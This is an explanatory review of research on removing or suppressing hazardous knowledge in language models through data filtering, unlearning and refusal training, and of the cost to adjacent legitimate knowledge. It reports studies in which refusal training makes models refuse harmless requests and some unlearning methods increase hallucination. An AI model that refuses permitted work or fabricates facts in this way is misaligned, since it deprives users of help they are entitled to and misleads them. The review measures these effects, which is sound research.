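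The study tested harmless biology with only 454 questions, taken from MMLU's high-school and college biology sets. If two separately trained models differed on 30% of them, which is a guess, the test would reliably detect only a loss of about 7 points or more.

### Moving the threshold

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiments with filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of documents. They describe the model size only as "medium".

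At the chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP's weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an error of 0.4 points on each score. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a much more capable model.

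A lower threshold removes more documents, including more harmless ones. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in natural science, which they measured with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Results in mathematics were noisy, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. At a threshold of 0.939, scores did not drop significantly on any harmless test. But MMLU has only about 760 high-school and college questions in biology and chemistry, so with the same 30% disagreement, comparing one pair of models would reliably detect only losses of at least 5 or 6 points.

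A classifier that does well on labelled examples can still be poor at filtering training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was the most accurate classifier on a set of AI-written test documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check, the filtered model's weapons score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the test documents.

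Filtering smaller pieces of text can reduce the damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their filter hides individual tokens instead of deleting whole documents, so an article about indoor farming that mentions salmonella can lose only a few words.

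Rathi and Radford varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Filtering tokens consistently damaged biology performance less than filtering documents did when both damaged medical performance equally. On multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly lowered the largest models' biology scores and had no effect on their scores in other sciences or the humanities.

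They also found that filtering documents had a drawback that a knowledge test would miss. They trained the finished models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents learned this badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

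### Cost as extra training

Many of these experiments measure prediction error, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A change in this number is hard to interpret, because early improvements take far less training than later ones. Researchers therefore convert it into compute, the amount of calculation used in training. They train unrestricted models of several sizes and fit a curve:

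error = α × C^(−β)

Here C is the compute, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The curve gives C′, the compute at which an unrestricted model would have the same error as the restricted one. Then:

compute penalty = 1 − C′/C

A penalty of 50% means an unrestricted model could do as well with half the compute. If the restricted model improves along the same curve, it needs 1/(1 − penalty) times as much compute to match the unrestricted one, or twice as much in this case.

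In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed articles classified as biology, about 4% of the text. Their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. On those three adjacent subjects, the weak filter's penalty was 7%, so matching an unfiltered model would take about 1.08 times as much training. The strict filter's penalty was 67%, which would take about three times as much training to make up.

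On history, culture and geography, the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, with penalties of −10% for the weak filter and −15% for the strict one. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered model, so they spent more of their training on these subjects. A test of unrelated subjects can therefore show no loss, or even a gain, because the developer replaced the removed text with text more useful for that test.

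The same conversion measures how well a filter works. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, hiding tokens left the model as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents left it as poor as one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how changing the weight would affect the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these adjustments so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the model, which a developer can then delete.

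Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small share of each layer's weights for biology. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. On a sample of other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. On the remaining text, all the weights could change. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

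The method's main advantage is that it can cope with dangerous text the classifier misses. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. Most of what the model learned from those tokens went into the reserved weights, so after the researchers deleted these weights, its Spanish was only as good as if it had trained normally on about one million Spanish tokens.

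However, selective gradient masking had a compute penalty of about 5% on general subjects in the Wikipedia experiment, while ordinary filtering had none. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, its penalty was 38%, between those of the weak and strict filters. The method also removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter.

One training run produces a model with the reserved weights and another without them, but the two are a poor substitute for a matched pair. Under the standard settings, the model was already bad at biology before the reserved weights were deleted, with a penalty of 85%. Comparing the two versions would therefore understate how much biology the method removes and miss any loss of general performance that both versions share. Looser settings reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but removed less biology afterwards.

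*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the model for each restricted subject. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Because each module can be switched on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. According to Anthropic, which worked on the project with the research company AE Studio, GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deleting a module did not degrade general performance. The tests measured only next-token prediction, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

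Moving knowledge into removable parts is harder once a model has finished training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested this with experts, sections of a model that handle different inputs. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the researchers deleted the experts meant to hold the dangerous knowledge. Masking stops new knowledge from entering the other weights but doesn't remove what they already contain.

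### Models trained on DNA

Developers of biological models that train on genetic sequences instead of text can leave out whole groups of organisms. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, is the best-known example, but descriptions of its data differ. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) describes the training set as having no viral genomes. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports that the released set includes bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The two accounts are compatible if the first means only viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

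Bacteriophages would then be a natural adjacent domain, since they are viruses that remained in the training data. But neither paper compares Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model also trained on the excluded viruses, so neither can show how much the exclusion reduced its general performance.

*ViroBench* (2026) tests DNA models on viruses and groups the models by how much viral data they trained on. The models also differ in design and size, so the groups are not matched pairs. The test may also not be very sensitive to training data. On one virus classification task, DNABERT-S, which trained on a wide range of viruses, scored 69.6, and a simple baseline neural network scored 66.2. On predicting which host a virus infects, the baseline scored 85.3 and DNABERT-S scored 80.6.

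### Is filtering free?

In models of up to about 7 billion parameters, filtering appears to have little effect on performance in unrelated subjects, though the *Deep Ignorance* results don't rule out a loss of a point or two on broad tests. In adjacent subjects, the loss ranges from too small to detect to large enough that making it up takes three times as much training, depending mostly on how much neighbouring text the filter removes.

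Larger models could behave differently. The results at a fixed training budget depend on replacing the removed text with other useful text, and a developer that already uses nearly all the good text available may have none left. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and projected that, with enough compute, models trained on unfiltered web data would overtake those trained on filtered data. This would take up to about 10^30 operations, roughly 30 million times what one *Deep Ignorance* model used. Safety filters usually remove much less text, so any similar effect would probably be smaller.

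The choice of subjects is a more immediate gap. The filtering studies test adjacent knowledge mainly with school and university questions in biology and chemistry, or with prediction error on scientific text. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training, so the study could not show whether filtering the training data makes an assistant's advice to a doctor worse. The evidence is even thinner for cybersecurity. GRAM included it as one of four subjects, but measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could still find and fix an ordinary bug.

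## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning starts from a trained model and usually needs only a modest amount of further training, so university researchers can afford to study it. They mostly use small models that anyone can download.

### Pushing down and holding in place

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Training then minimises a sum of two penalties. In the general form that Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, give for most existing methods, it is:

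total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still does well on the forget set, and the retain loss rises when the model gets worse on the retain set. The developer chooses λ. A larger λ protects more of the model's other knowledge but usually leaves more of the unwanted knowledge in place.

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training adjusts a language model's weights to raise p(x), the probability the model gives to each training text x. Gradient ascent adjusts them to lower that probability, by minimising log p(x) over the forget set. The problem is that log p(x) falls towards minus infinity as p(x) approaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, including weights the model also uses for other subjects.

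Negative preference optimization (NPO), which dates from 2024, pushes in the same direction but lets the push fade. Its forget loss is:

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = p(x) / p₀(x)

Here p₀(x) is the probability the original model assigned to the text, and β controls how quickly the push fades. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient ascent push multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). That factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the model assigns the text a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth.

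The fading makes a visible difference on TOFU, a benchmark in which models unlearn the biographies of invented authors. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for gradient ascent and NPO, each with two kinds of retain term. When the models had to forget 1% of the authors, all four versions scored between 0.63 and 0.67 for utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 5%, both gradient ascent versions scored zero, while the NPO versions scored 0.52 and 0.55. TOFU's utility score is a harmonic mean of several measures, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero, and the gradient ascent models may still have kept some abilities.

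At 10%, one version of gradient ascent scored 0.56 and the other scored zero. A method that collapses on a medium-sized forget set but not on a larger one is probably very sensitive to its training settings, and adding a retain term alone doesn't reliably prevent this collapse.

### RMU and the WMDP study

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) interferes with the model's activations instead of its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge that the filtering studies also used. The method picks one layer of the model and draws a random direction u, which then stays fixed. Its two-part loss is:

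forget loss = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

M(t) stands for the activations at the chosen layer in the model being trained, and M₀(t) for those in a frozen copy of the original. The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance. The developer sets c, the size of the target, and α, the weight on the retain loss.

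The first term pushes the activations for every piece of dangerous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, c·u, which later layers have trouble processing. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Unlike gradient ascent's loss, this forget loss has a lower bound. It reaches zero when the activations equal c·u, and then it stops pushing them. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

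The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down as about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, the experts asked about knowledge that precedes or is closely related to the most dangerous material. Li and colleagues applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity because they were less sure that the benefits in chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

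| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU lowered these models' accuracy on the dangerous questions most of the way to 25%, the score expected from guessing, while lowering their MMLU scores by only one or two points. This was a large advance in 2024. Three earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B lowered MMLU by between 7 and 17 points and removed less of the dangerous biology knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web page announcing the study, described MMLU accuracy under an earlier version of RMU as "nearly untouched".

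The results for individual subjects were worse. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of general biology and computer science, but Li and colleagues found that RMU "unlearns too much". It also removed knowledge of two adjacent subjects, the introductory virology that a nursing student needs and the computer security that a junior system administrator needs.

This would hardly show in the overall score, because MMLU has only 166 questions on virology and 100 on computer security, under 2% of its 14,042. If Zephyr-7B started near its overall accuracy in both subjects and fell to chance, it would lose about 88 correct answers. That would lower the average by only 0.6 points, though this is more than half of the one-point drop in the table.

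The choice of retain set helps explain the damage. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite different from the forget set, because training on similar text could restore the knowledge it was meant to remove. They used general Wikipedia articles instead, so the retain loss did little to protect knowledge of virology in particular.

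### Why the damage collects nearby

A model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers rather than storing each fact separately, and texts on related subjects get similar lists. Training that changes how the model responds to one list therefore also changes how it responds to similar lists.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work this out for linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its prediction for an example x is x·θ, which means multiplying each number in x by the matching weight in θ and adding up the results. One step of gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f moves the weights along x_f itself, by some amount s. The prediction for any other example x_q then changes by:

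x_q · (s x_f) = s × (x_q · x_f)

The product x_q · x_f measures how much the two examples overlap. If they have nothing in common, the product is zero and the prediction for x_q does not change. Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected extra error, compared with a model retrained without the deleted example, is proportional to (x_q · x_f)², apart from a remainder that shrinks as the training data grows. The overlap is squared because the error in regression is squared.

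They also study a method that trains on random labels for the forget set in logistic regression, a similarly simple model that sorts examples into two classes. Adding the whole retain set to the training restores the model's agreement with the retrained one on every retained example, but not on new examples that overlap with the forget set. A developer who measured collateral loss only on the retain set could therefore find none and still ship a model that gives worse answers to a virologist's new question.

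Their experiments use image classifiers, not language models. In one, they deleted half of the couch pictures from a 100-category classifier's training data and compared several unlearning methods with full retraining. Influence unlearning came within 0.6 points of the retrained model's overall test accuracy, but was 17.6 points less accurate than that model on test pictures of couches.

A model retrained without the removed data is a stricter baseline than the original model. A classifier that never saw half of the couch examples is bound to be worse at couches, and comparing the unlearned classifier's score with its score excludes that unavoidable loss. For dangerous biology, the equivalent would be to compare an unlearned model with one trained on filtered data. If both were equally weak in virology, the weakness would come from the missing knowledge, not from a poor unlearning method.

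### Measuring distance in language models

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They used RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget what it knows about 200 real public figures while keeping its knowledge of related people and things. For questions in the retain set, they measured how close the model's representation was to the forget set and how far its answer drifted from the original model's after unlearning. Their plot shows more drift for questions closer to the forget set, as Dolgova and Stich's theory predicts. They measured drift by word overlap between the two answers, so some harmless rewording may count as damage.

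Their main results show that a broad test can miss such losses almost entirely. The original model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, scored 87.6 on questions about neighbouring knowledge and 63.3 on MMLU. After unlearning with each of 15 methods and variants, its MMLU score stayed between 62.7 and 63.6, but its score on neighbouring knowledge fell to between 61.4 and 81.4, a loss of 6 to 26 points.

Xu and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model for the text it writes. One component samples examples of knowledge to keep more often if they are close to the knowledge being removed. Adding this component raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, and forgetting barely changed.

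This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experience that similar retain text undid the unlearning. The difference may be due to the material. Facts about one singer are easy to separate from facts about another, but a harmless paper on how a virus enters cells may contain much of the same information as a dangerous one.

In *PREUNLEARN* (June 2026), Su, Shah and Le sort the damage from unlearning into three layers: intended damage to the forget set, same-domain damage to other passages on the same subject, and irrelevant-domain damage to passages on other subjects. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They measured damage mainly by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For one combination of method and model, gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, they also wrote a multiple-choice quiz about the passages.

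| Layer of damage | Perplexity after unlearning, as a multiple of before | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 4.97 | 61.4% → 52.1% |
| Same-domain | 3.49 | 57.9% → 54.3% |
| Irrelevant-domain | 2.31 | 59.0% → 56.2% |

The average increases in perplexity followed the same order for both models and all three unlearning methods that Su and colleagues tried. On the quiz, accuracy fell less than one percentage point further on the same subject than on irrelevant ones, so the decline in damage with distance is much clearer in perplexity than in accuracy. Gradient ascent again had no retain term, so wide damage is expected. NPO and the third method, UNDIAL, did far less damage, raising perplexity even on the forget set by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65.

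The damage also varied a lot from one forget set to another under identical settings. Su and colleagues therefore tried to predict it before any unlearning took place. Their target is a ratio:

spillover = log(perplexity increase on the other text) / log(perplexity increase on the forget set)

Both increases are multiples, as in the table. A spillover of 0 means the model does no worse on the other text, and 1 means its performance there drops as much as on the forget set. Applied to the averages in the table, the formula gives 0.78 for the same domain and 0.52 for irrelevant ones.

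The predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length and variety. The most informative feature was the distance between the sets' average positions in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. Damage was lower when this distance was greater. The accuracy of the predictions is less clear. Su and colleagues report rank correlations (where 1 means a perfect ordering) of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent on subjects left out of the predictor's training, but another table in their paper gives only 0.54 to 0.59 for the three methods on Llama under what appears to be the same test.

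Even the lower figures would help a developer decide which candidate forget set to try first, or where to add retain data, but they are too weak to replace a test of the finished model. Su and colleagues did not try RMU, which changes activations directly and might spread its damage differently.

### The price of each unit of forgetting

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, weigh damage against forgetting in RWKU+, an extension of the public-figures benchmark from May 2026. Its main measure is:

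retain cost = fall in accuracy on the retain set / fall in accuracy on the forget set

A retain cost of 0.3 means that the model lost 0.3 points of knowledge it should have kept for every point it was supposed to lose.

| Method | What the training does | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Makes the true text less likely | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | The same, with a fading push | 0.33 | 0.51 |
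| Rejection tuning | Teaches the model to decline | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| AltPO | Teaches it to prefer invented answers | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Counterfactual tuning | Trains it on passages of false facts | 1.30 | 1.60 |

Counterfactual tuning did more harm to the knowledge it was meant to spare than to its target. The ratio of these two losses can vary between studies of the same method. Xu and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B with the public-figures benchmark, and the model lost only 8.5 points on the forget set and 7.8 on neighbouring knowledge. That gives a ratio of 0.92, against 0.28 in the other study. The two studies scored answers differently and evidently carried the unlearning to different degrees, so their ratios aren't comparable.

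Training a model on false replacement facts appeals to researchers because the model learns to give a definite answer instead of gibberish or a refusal. Ye and colleagues found two reasons why this method reduces general performance so much.

The invented facts often contradict each other. One training passage may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as London. Nearly half the pairs of such passages pulled the weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages. When the researchers generated a consistent set of falsehoods, accuracy on the forget set fell from 48.8% to 37.6%, while accuracy on the retain set hardly changed (57.2% and 56.6%). By the same formula, that lowers the retain cost from about 0.80 to 0.65. A mixture with 90% consistent passages did not produce a similar improvement in forgetting.

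A model trained to state falsehoods about one person also starts to fabricate elsewhere. Ye and colleagues used HaluEval, a large test of hallucination, the tendency to present made-up information as fact. The original Llama model avoided hallucination 70.8% of the time. That fell to 38.2% after counterfactual tuning and 45.4% after AltPO. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered the score by only about 5 points. Two refusal-based methods raised it, but they suspect this is only because the test gives higher scores to models that decline more often.

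This kind of fabrication is a serious collateral loss, because it affects subjects unrelated to the forget set, and MMLU may not detect it. In the experiment on contradictory facts, the models trained on falsehoods scored between 62% and 63% on MMLU, about the same as the unmodified Llama model in Xu and colleagues' tests. A model can evidently become much more likely to make things up and still pick the right answer from four options.

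### Steering the change around legitimate work

If damage depends on overlap, one remedy is to allow only weight changes that don't overlap with legitimate work. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tried this in October on four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The method starts with 2,076 harmless requests, each written as the counterpart of a hazardous one. It runs them through the model, records the activations entering certain late layers, and finds the directions along which these activations mostly vary. On average, 8% of the available directions captured 95% of the variation. The method then applies gradient ascent to text about cyberattacks, but protects these directions by removing them from each activation before the weight change acts on it. The layer's output for an activation h changes by ΔW·P·h, where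 ΔW is the change to the weights and P removes the protected directions. If h lies entirely within those directions, P·h = 0 and the output stays the same.

The guarantee is mathematically sound, but the experiments don't show that the method reduces harm to adjacent work. Ronchetti reports that the main version kept accuracy on 519 new harmless requests at or near 100% for all four models. This score measures only whether the model complied with the request, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. All four models also scored at or near 100% before unlearning. In a control run on Qwen3.5-4B, the same kind of training without the protection didn't lower the score either, so this test can't show whether the protection works.

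The clearest improvement was in refusals. Qwen3.5-4B complied with 22.5% of the hazardous requests before unlearning and 3.9% afterwards. Its knowledge barely changed, as the scores for the main version of the method show:

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
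| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Only Granite lost much of its dangerous knowledge, and its MMLU score fell about two points for each point it lost on the cybersecurity test. Protecting more directions raised its MMLU score back to 43.3%, but also raised its cybersecurity score to 33.3%. Ronchetti notes that MMLU scores fell wherever cybersecurity scores dropped substantially. The protected directions came from requests similar to the hazardous ones, so the method didn't specifically protect the many other subjects on MMLU. The study didn't compare the method directly with RMU or NPO, so it doesn't show whether the method protects a security engineer's ordinary work better than they do.

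Suppressed knowledge can sometimes return even when a model scores badly on a test of it, so a small drop in general performance may mean only that the method removed little of that knowledge.

### From small open models to frontier models

Researchers still run much of this work on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) both use it for their WMDP tests, and both use MMLU to check what knowledge the model kept. Sharing a model makes new methods easy to compare with RMU. But Zephyr-7B answered only 58% of MMLU questions correctly before any unlearning, and today's frontier models are much more capable.

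Damage probably concentrates near the forget set in frontier models too, as it does in simple regressions, image classifiers and language models from several families. This happens because models share representations between subjects, which frontier models also do.

The size of the loss is much less certain. RMU lowered MMLU scores by 1.0 points on Zephyr-7B, 2.0 on Yi-34B and 1.1 on Mixtral, but three models from different developers can't establish a trend with model size. A larger model might separate neighbouring subjects more cleanly, which would reduce the overlap and the harm, but it also has more knowledge that unlearning could remove. A model that barely beats guessing on expert immunology has little of that knowledge to lose, so experiments on small models can't show how much adjacent expert knowledge unlearning would remove from a model that has it.

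These studies mostly remove facts and check for them with short questions. But in cybersecurity, a frontier model's dangerous ability is a skill it uses over many steps, as it reads code, runs programs and revises its approach. None of the studies tested whether a model that had unlearned attack techniques could still find and repair an ordinary bug in a large program.

A frontier developer could run that test far more cheaply than a test of data filtering, because it already has the model from before unlearning. The questions and tasks would have to come from adjacent domains and appear in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

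## Training a model to refuse

Most assistants the public uses have had some form of refusal training, so its side effects reach far more people than those of unlearning.

Training a model to refuse some requests can make it refuse harmless ones too, or give worse answers to the requests it accepts. A biologist using the model will notice a refusal at once, but may never notice that an answer is slightly worse because of the training.

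### How a model learns to decline

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects harmful questions, writes a polite refusal for each, and trains the model to imitate the refusals.

In a second stage, people or another AI model usually compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to write responses that the reward model scores higher. If the reviewers prefer a refusal whenever a question mentions a pathogen, the main model will learn to refuse questions about vaccines too.

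Developers can also train a model to follow a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for o1 and o3. OpenAI attached the relevant policy to each sensitive request, told a model to consult it, and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. Another model filtered out the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that the finished model would apply the policy from memory. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing or complying correctly.

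### The alignment tax

Training of this kind can lower a model's general ability, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI saw scores fall on several standard language tests after they trained the InstructGPT models on human preferences. They reduced the loss by mixing pretraining text into this training.

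*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a later, broader study by Lin and colleagues. In that study, preference training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Merging the weights of different versions of a model worked best of the remedies they tried, though a slight loss remained.

This early work provides little evidence about the effect of refusals in particular, because preference training also teaches a model to follow instructions and adopt a certain tone. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

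### Safety training on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of refusals much better in *Safety Tax*. They studied three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Different research groups had made these models by adding reasoning training to the same ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and safe responses, going through each dataset five times. Every response in DirectRefusal has the same kind of short, fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal. SafeChain's responses contain long chains of reasoning from a larger DeepSeek model.

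The researchers measured safety by asking each model 1,000 other harmful questions and counting the harmful answers. They measured reasoning in all three models with GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

| Model | Safety data | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6% → 35.4% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
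| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | SafeChain | 55.6% → 54.5% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5% → 34.8% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made the models much safer but much less capable. On GPQA, it removed the entire gain from reasoning training, and in two cases the score fell below the original Qwen model's 40.4%.

SafeChain lowered reasoning scores less than DirectRefusal did, but it also improved safety less. With SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer. Huang and colleagues also gave s1.1-32B two mathematics tests, and its average over all three tests fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. For each one-point drop in harmful answers, that average fell by about half a point with DirectRefusal and a quarter of a point with SafeChain. SafeChain's lower ratio might not hold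 if training continued until the model was as safe as it was with DirectRefusal.

The smaller losses are also uncertain. The DeepSeek model's one-point drop on GPQA with SafeChain is two questions out of 198. Even the seven-point drop for s1.1-32B could be chance if training changed whether the model answered correctly on 30% of the questions, a figure that is a guess. The evidence is better on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where SafeChain lowered the same model's score from 91.6% to 87.4%. That drop is three standard errors if training changed whether the model answered correctly on 10% of the problems.

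Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, reported that training on it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found that it made reasoning worse. Both could be right about their own models, since the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

One possible reason the models got worse at mathematics after training on a thousand refusals is that they learned to think briefly about everything, having seen the same short thought thousands of times. But *Mitigating Safety Tax* also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models may also have refused some test questions, which would lower their accuracy just as wrong answers do. A control model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless material would have helped to separate these causes.

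The set-up was also probably harsher than commercial practice, because the last stage of training used only safety data. DeepSeek's account of its R1 model describes a final stage that trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

Huang and colleagues trained on a broad range of harms, which is the main limitation of their study for judging restrictions in a few domains. One question they treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word. Refusals confined to virology would cover a much smaller range of requests, so they might reduce a model's performance in mathematics less. They could still cause a loss concentrated in immunology, which GPQA would barely detect.

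### Attempts to shrink the loss

Several groups have since tried to make models safer without this loss. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost little with SafeChain because the examples came from a closely related model and resembled the DeepSeek model's own output. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes that idea further by steering a model towards refusing and training it on the safety reasoning it then writes. The method balanced safety and reasoning well on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Another method, RPSA, freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning and applies safety training to the rest.

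*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) grades a model's reasoning and its final answer separately, since a model can reason through a dangerous procedure and then decline to share it. Training lowered the share of unsafe reasoning from 77.3% to 8.0%, and of unsafe answers from 53.4% to 1.3%. Adding a penalty for responses with unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer lowered the two figures to 6.7% and 1.0%. The penalty also raised scores on all four reasoning tests compared with the same method without it, but this doesn't establish that the finished model reasons as well as the original.

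*SAVeR²* (2026), from November, uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and trains on examples of moderate difficulty. It also gives the safety tax a formal definition. If J₀ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J its score afterwards, then:

safety tax = J₀ − J if the score fell, and zero otherwise

The definition is convenient but has two weaknesses. It attributes the whole fall in score to safety training, including any part that extra training of any kind would have caused. It also counts chance losses but ignores chance gains. If safety training has no effect on true accuracy and the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, as for a 500-question test with 10% disagreement between the models before and after training, the average "tax" would still be about 0.6 points. Reporting the signed difference with its confidence interval avoids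 this second problem.

The survey's definition is worse because it describes the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The 2026 results suggest that much of the loss in *Safety Tax* came from the choice of training data and method, but they don't show that the loss is zero. These groups also worked on harmful requests in general, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Refusing harmless requests

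A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing people may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, the first benchmark for this problem, has 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten kinds, many of which use alarming words in a harmless sense. It also includes unsafe prompts with similar wording, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. In its tests of 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

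The newest models refuse very few benign requests on general tests of this kind. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused 0.09% of benign requests on sensitive subjects. The test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, with production classifiers off. The model refused 0.47% on Anthropic's consumer site, where it also receives a system prompt.

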